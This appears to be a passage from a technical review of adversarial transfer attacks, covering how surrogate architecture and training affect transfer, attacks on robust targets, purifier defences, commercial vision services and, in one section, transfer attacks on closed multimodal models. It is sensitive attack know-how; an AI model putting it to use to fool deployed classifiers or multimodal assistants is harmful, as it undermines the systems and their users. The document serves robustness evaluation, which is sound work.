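The first difference compares two surrogates on one target, and the second compares them on another. The result is the average advantage, in percentage points, of using a surrogate of the same kind as the target.

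With the strong attack in tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 on 97.3% of images and DeiT-B on 52.4%. Examples made on ViT-B fooled them on 71.7% and 71.2%. The match effect, which is the average gain when the source and target are the same type of network, is ½ · ((97.3 − 71.7) + (71.2 − 52.4)), or about 22 points. ViT-B's examples fooled its close relative DeiT-B no more often than VGG-19 because VGG-19 is an easy target. With ConvNeXt-B in place of VGG-19, the effect falls to 12 points, which fits ConvNeXt-B's mix of convolutional and transformer design. Both estimates still include the effects of differences in training.

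### An experiment that would isolate architecture

ResNet18 suits a cleaner test of architectural similarity because He and colleagues found that removing its skip connections barely changes its error. An evaluator could train several copies with skip connections and several without, using the same data, recipe and image size and varying only the starting weights. The two groups would then differ in one structural feature and have almost the same accuracy.

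The evaluator would make examples on every copy, test them on all the others and calculate the match effect on images that every copy classifies correctly. Suppose the average rates came out like this:

| Surrogate | Target with skip connections | Target without |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 70% | 58% |
| Without | 60% | 64% |

The match effect for these invented figures is ½ · (10 + 6) = 8 points. A result near zero would mean that sharing skip connections does not itself create shared weaknesses, even if a surrogate with skip connections produces better examples overall. Repeating the attack at a small and a large budget would show whether the effect fades as perturbations grow, as the advantage of aligned gradients did in Liu and colleagues' results.

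To compare architecture with data and training, the evaluator could train both versions on each half of the training images with each of two recipes. That gives eight kinds of network, and the same formula can measure the advantage of sharing a design, a half of the data or a recipe. The evaluator would need several copies of each kind, because two networks that differ only in their starting weights can have different transfer rates.

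The effect of replacing convolution with attention is harder to test fairly, because a training recipe that works well for ResNet18 may work badly for a transformer. Training both architectures with both recipes would reveal this problem, and the evaluator could then compare pairs of models with similar accuracy. A version of ResNet18 that reads the image in separate patches but keeps its later convolutions would help separate the effect of the input layer from that of attention.

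## How training, defences and deployment change the result

How well adversarial examples made on ResNet18 transfer depends heavily on how the ResNet18 was trained. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with many methods and attacked each version with PGD at 8/255. Examples made on the worst version fooled four other networks on 16% to 23% of images, compared with 97% to 100% for the best version.

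### Training the surrogate

| Training of ResNet18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, strongest setting | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 31.3% | 27.6% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| Label smoothing, mildest setting | 47.5% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
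| SAM | 97.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which differed by a few points at most, so chance differences between runs explain very little of the range.

Training ResNet18 with Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, all of which change the labels, made it a much worse surrogate. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, and label smoothing gives a little of the probability to the wrong classes. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image but keeps its label, did almost no harm at its mildest setting.

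The augmentations that gave the most accurate surrogates also gave the least transferable examples. Modern training recipes often include Mixup or CutMix, so examples made on two public sets of ResNet18 weights could transfer at very different rates even if the weights have similar accuracy. Comparing the PyTorch and Hugging Face weights would show how much this matters on ImageNet.

The methods at the bottom of the table make the network less sensitive to small changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights at which the training loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Jacobian regularisation penalises a network whose class scores change sharply when the pixels change.

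### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training alters images to fool the network as it learns, and trains the network to give those images their true labels. The training budget limits the size of these alterations and can differ from the budget of a later attack.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s with different training budgets as surrogates for targeted attacks on ImageNet. They ran 300 steps at 16/255 on 1,000 images. The table shows how often each target model predicted the chosen class.

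| Training budget (L2) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, so it differs from ResNet-50 in its task as well as its architecture. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled CLIP, but those made on the robust ResNet-50s fooled it more often.

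A 16/255 perturbation of a 224 by 224 image can have an L2 norm of about 24, more than 200 times the training budget of 0.1. The slightly robust ResNet-50 therefore offered little defence against these attacks, but it was a much better surrogate. Convolutional targets were most vulnerable when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were more vulnerable when it was 1.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the peak by a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. A network is smooth if its gradient changes little as the pixels change. Suppose the loss is near a minimum at the clean image, so that the gradient there is close to zero. The most that a perturbation with L2 norm ε can then raise the loss is about

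largest rise ≈ ½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training reduces this rise, and so it reduces σ. An attacker benefits because the gradient of a smoother surrogate remains a good guide further from the clean image.

Adversarial training also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets, which reduces transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that small training budgets made the network much smoother and reduced the similarity only slightly. At larger budgets, the network gained almost no more smoothness, but the similarity kept falling. Transfer should therefore rise and then fall as the training budget grows, and their results showed this pattern.

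Smoothness alone does not determine which surrogate is best. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat Jacobian regularisation in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons, although Jacobian regularisation produced smoother networks. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Jacobian regularisation beat SAM in all 12, so the CIFAR-10 ranking for ResNet18 may not hold for larger photographs.

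### Early stopping and flat minima

Training a surrogate for too long can also make its adversarial examples transfer less well. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, and attacked it after each one. They divided the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55 for all nine targets, including a ResNet-18.

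One earlier explanation was that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. Gubri and colleagues tested it by training surrogates on two versions of CIFAR-10 altered by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and the other with mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, transfer should have kept falling for the first surrogate and kept rising for the second. Instead, transfer from both peaked partway through training and then declined.

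The timing of the learning-rate cut mattered more. When Gubri and colleagues moved the cut to a different epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it, unless the cut came before the network had learned the basics. The training loss also became less sharp just after each cut. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, so the network may have learned something too specific to its own weights. A training method designed to find flat minima improved transfer by up to 47 points over early stopping, which supports this account.

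These results come from ResNet50 surrogates, and Gubri and colleagues used ResNet18 only as a target. SAM's success with ResNet18 suggests that flat minima help there too. Anyone who trains their own ResNet18 surrogate should record which epoch's weights they used, since the final weights may not be the best for an attack.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training protects a target very well against examples made on ordinary networks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested attacks at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. LGV, a transfer attack that uses several retrained versions of one surrogate, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images and an adversarially trained one on 2.9%.

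They also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet18. The two transfer attacks in the next table used WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50, as the surrogate.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | One ordinary surrogate | 1.3% |
| LGV | Versions of one ordinary surrogate | 2.3% |
| BASES | Ten ordinary surrogates and queries to the target | 2.4% |
| TREMBA | Four ordinary surrogates and queries to the target | 4.1% |
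| Square | Queries only | 20.6% |
| AutoAttack | The target itself | 50.5% |

BASES and TREMBA both included an ordinary ResNet18 among their surrogates, so an attacker who added one to a group still had little success. Djilani and colleagues conclude that simple adversarial training is sufficient against most black-box attacks. This fairly describes attacks from ordinary surrogates, and even at 16/255 only attacks that query the target exceeded a 20% success rate. But Square, which needs no surrogate, fooled the target on a fifth of images, and AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks, fooled it on half.

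Transfer rates also gave a misleading ranking of the adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack succeeded more often on ResNet18 than on ResNet-50 (43.8%) or WideResNet-50-2 (42.9%). With the LGV transfer attack, ResNet18 had the lowest rate of the three, although the differences were less than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

A high published rate on an adversarially trained target can also be misleading, because these networks misclassify many unaltered images. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 35.0% of all images correctly. If AutoAttack's 43.8% success rate counts only images that the network first classified correctly, the clean accuracy was 35.0 / (1 − 0.438), or about 62%, and the clean error about 38%. For ResNet18, the same calculation gives about 49%.

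In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an adversarially trained target misclassifies roughly 40% of adversarial images. That figure includes images the target would misclassify without an attack, so most of the 40% may be unrelated to the attacks. The exact share is uncertain because the benchmark's images and target may differ from those used by Djilani and colleagues.

### Attacking robust networks with robust surrogates

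Examples made on one adversarially trained network fool another adversarially trained network more often than examples made on an ordinary network do. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked eight large ImageNet architectures with examples made on four smaller ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They used a momentum-based attack at 16/255 on 2,000 images. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean more transfer.

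| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching to a robust surrogate lowered accuracy by another 35 points on the robust targets and another 6 on the ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues also conclude that robust surrogates are more effective against robust targets than against ordinary ones, because accuracy under attack was 13.2% on the robust targets and 26.6% on the ordinary ones. That comparison is less reliable, since the robust targets probably had lower accuracy before the attack.

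Djilani and colleagues also found that robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones against robust targets, but the advantage was much smaller, at about 6 points on average. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates did 35 points worse.

The budget probably explains much of this disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD at 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 32.2% of images when they attacked it directly. At that budget, most examples made on a robust surrogate don't fool the surrogate itself. At 16/255, the attacker can fool the robust surrogate far more often, and the perturbations that do so may also affect ordinary networks.

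Their results at 16/255 fit this account. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ordinary versions of ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on about 6% of images on average. Examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the same three networks on about 78%. Robustness may not explain the whole increase, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture. General damage to the image could also explain part of it, since two sets of examples with the same budget can damage an image to different degrees. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that high untargeted rates at 16/255 may reflect such damage.

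Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that breaking one robust network exposes others with the same kind of defence. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 transferred to a robust network just 0.4% of the time, while direct attacks on most of the four robust networks succeeded far more often. OPS, a much more elaborate attack, averaged 5.9%, so the surrogate's training mattered more than the attack method.

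### Defences that clean the image

Some defences, called purifiers, are meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. They may blur or compress the image, or add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Purifier | Errors on unaltered images | Errors when the attack ignores the purifier | Errors when the attack includes a different purifier |
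|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter (blurring) | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |

Nearly all of DiffPure's 6.0% in the middle column is clean error, so the attack there had little effect. The attack in the last column used gradients computed through another diffusion purifier, and its examples succeeded against DiffPure on most images. A purifier that stops ordinary ResNet18 examples may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who expects some kind of purifier.

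The attacker in this test had access to the exact ResNet-50 that classified the purified images. The results show that attacks transfer between purifiers, but the test did not measure how often they would succeed if the classifier were also different.

### Commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues tested transfer to four deployed systems: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces by gender. Their surrogates included ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, with and without pretraining. Nine attack methods and several kinds of training gave 180 settings, each applied to 200 images per task.

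The services return several labels with confidence scores, and those labels do not match the ImageNet classes. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained. The rates depend on these thresholds and include images that a service would have misclassified without the attack, so they do not show which services are more secure.

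| Service | Average for attacks from ResNets | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The noise moved every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1, or about 26/255. Mao and colleagues redrew it until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times, without using the surrogate's gradient. They present the result as evidence that a large L2 norm helps transfer.

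The same result also suggests that general damage to the image, rather than weaknesses shared with the surrogate, could explain much of the measured success. The average in the table includes several attacks that make very small perturbations, so FGSM is a fairer comparison for the noise. In the study's regression, FGSM's estimated success rate is roughly 14% to 31%, depending on the service, and the noise did better on all four services.

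Several conclusions from laboratory tests did not hold on these services:

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Simpler surrogates are better | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did equally well on objects. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 by about 2 points on gender. |
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | No architecture was consistently best. |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | The surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3% to 10% of responses on average. |
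| One step transfers better than many | This held. FGSM beat PGD by about 7 points on objects. |

The surrogate's training also mattered less than it did in the CIFAR-10 tests. Adversarial training and data augmentation each changed the success rate on objects by about one percentage point or less. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say this conflicts with their findings, but the two studies used different augmentations. Mao and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured images without changing their labels, whereas the most harmful methods in the CIFAR-10 tests mixed labels. Noisy measurements on the services could also hide a moderate effect.

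### Multimodal models

Recent tests on deployed systems mostly use multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to a larger gap between surrogate and target. Its tests on commercial models therefore added several surrogates and random changes to the input.

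Attacks designed for closed-source multimodal models have high success rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to fool. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1,000 image pairs each. Its attack had an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method.

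Those rates cannot be compared with ImageNet transfer rates, because a model that answers in words has no fixed list of classes and each study has to define success for itself. A better attack raised the success rate on the same models by more than 20 percentage points, which shows how quickly a result can go out of date.

*JECA^2* (2026), a study of models that detect manipulated images, describes a sound way to score such tests. The score includes only fake images that the model recognised as fake before the attack, and ambiguous answers count as failed attacks. The paper also recommends keeping the exact model name, the date, the prompt, the scoring rule and every raw response, because a provider can change a model at any time.

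### What a tester may conclude

A successful transfer proves that the target fails on that particular image within that budget. A failed one proves much less, because some other perturbation of the same size may succeed. Let c be the target's clean accuracy and R the clean-corrected transfer rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the target would classify correctly whatever perturbation the attacker chose within the budget. The transfer test gives only an upper limit on it:

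robust accuracy ≤ c · (1 − R)

The adversarially trained ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of about 51%, and LGV's success rate against it was 2.3%, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50%. AutoAttack lowered this upper limit to 25.3%, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

An undefended target can also have a low transfer rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ViT-B on 3.0% of images. The rate was 71.4% when they made the examples on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead, so a tester who had used only the ResNet-50 might have mistaken this ViT-B for a robust model.

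The same caution applies to a low rate from one ResNet18. It supports a narrow conclusion, that this attack from these weights rarely works on this target at this budget. Besides the attack settings and the target's clean error, a tester should report:

- the surrogate's exact weights, training recipe and epoch
- the target's training, and any purifier or other processing in front of it
- for a commercial service, the model name, date, prompt, confidence threshold and accepted labels.

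Some further tests on the same images would show whether the low rate comes from the target or from the choice of surrogate:

- the same attack from an ordinary network of another family and from an adversarially trained one
- a direct attack, if the tester has the target's weights, or an attack by queries if not
- an attack that takes any purifier into account.

If the direct attack succeeds where transfer failed, the target is vulnerable and ResNet18 was a poor surrogate for it. If all of these attacks fail, the evidence for robustness is much stronger, but it covers only the attacks and budgets tested.
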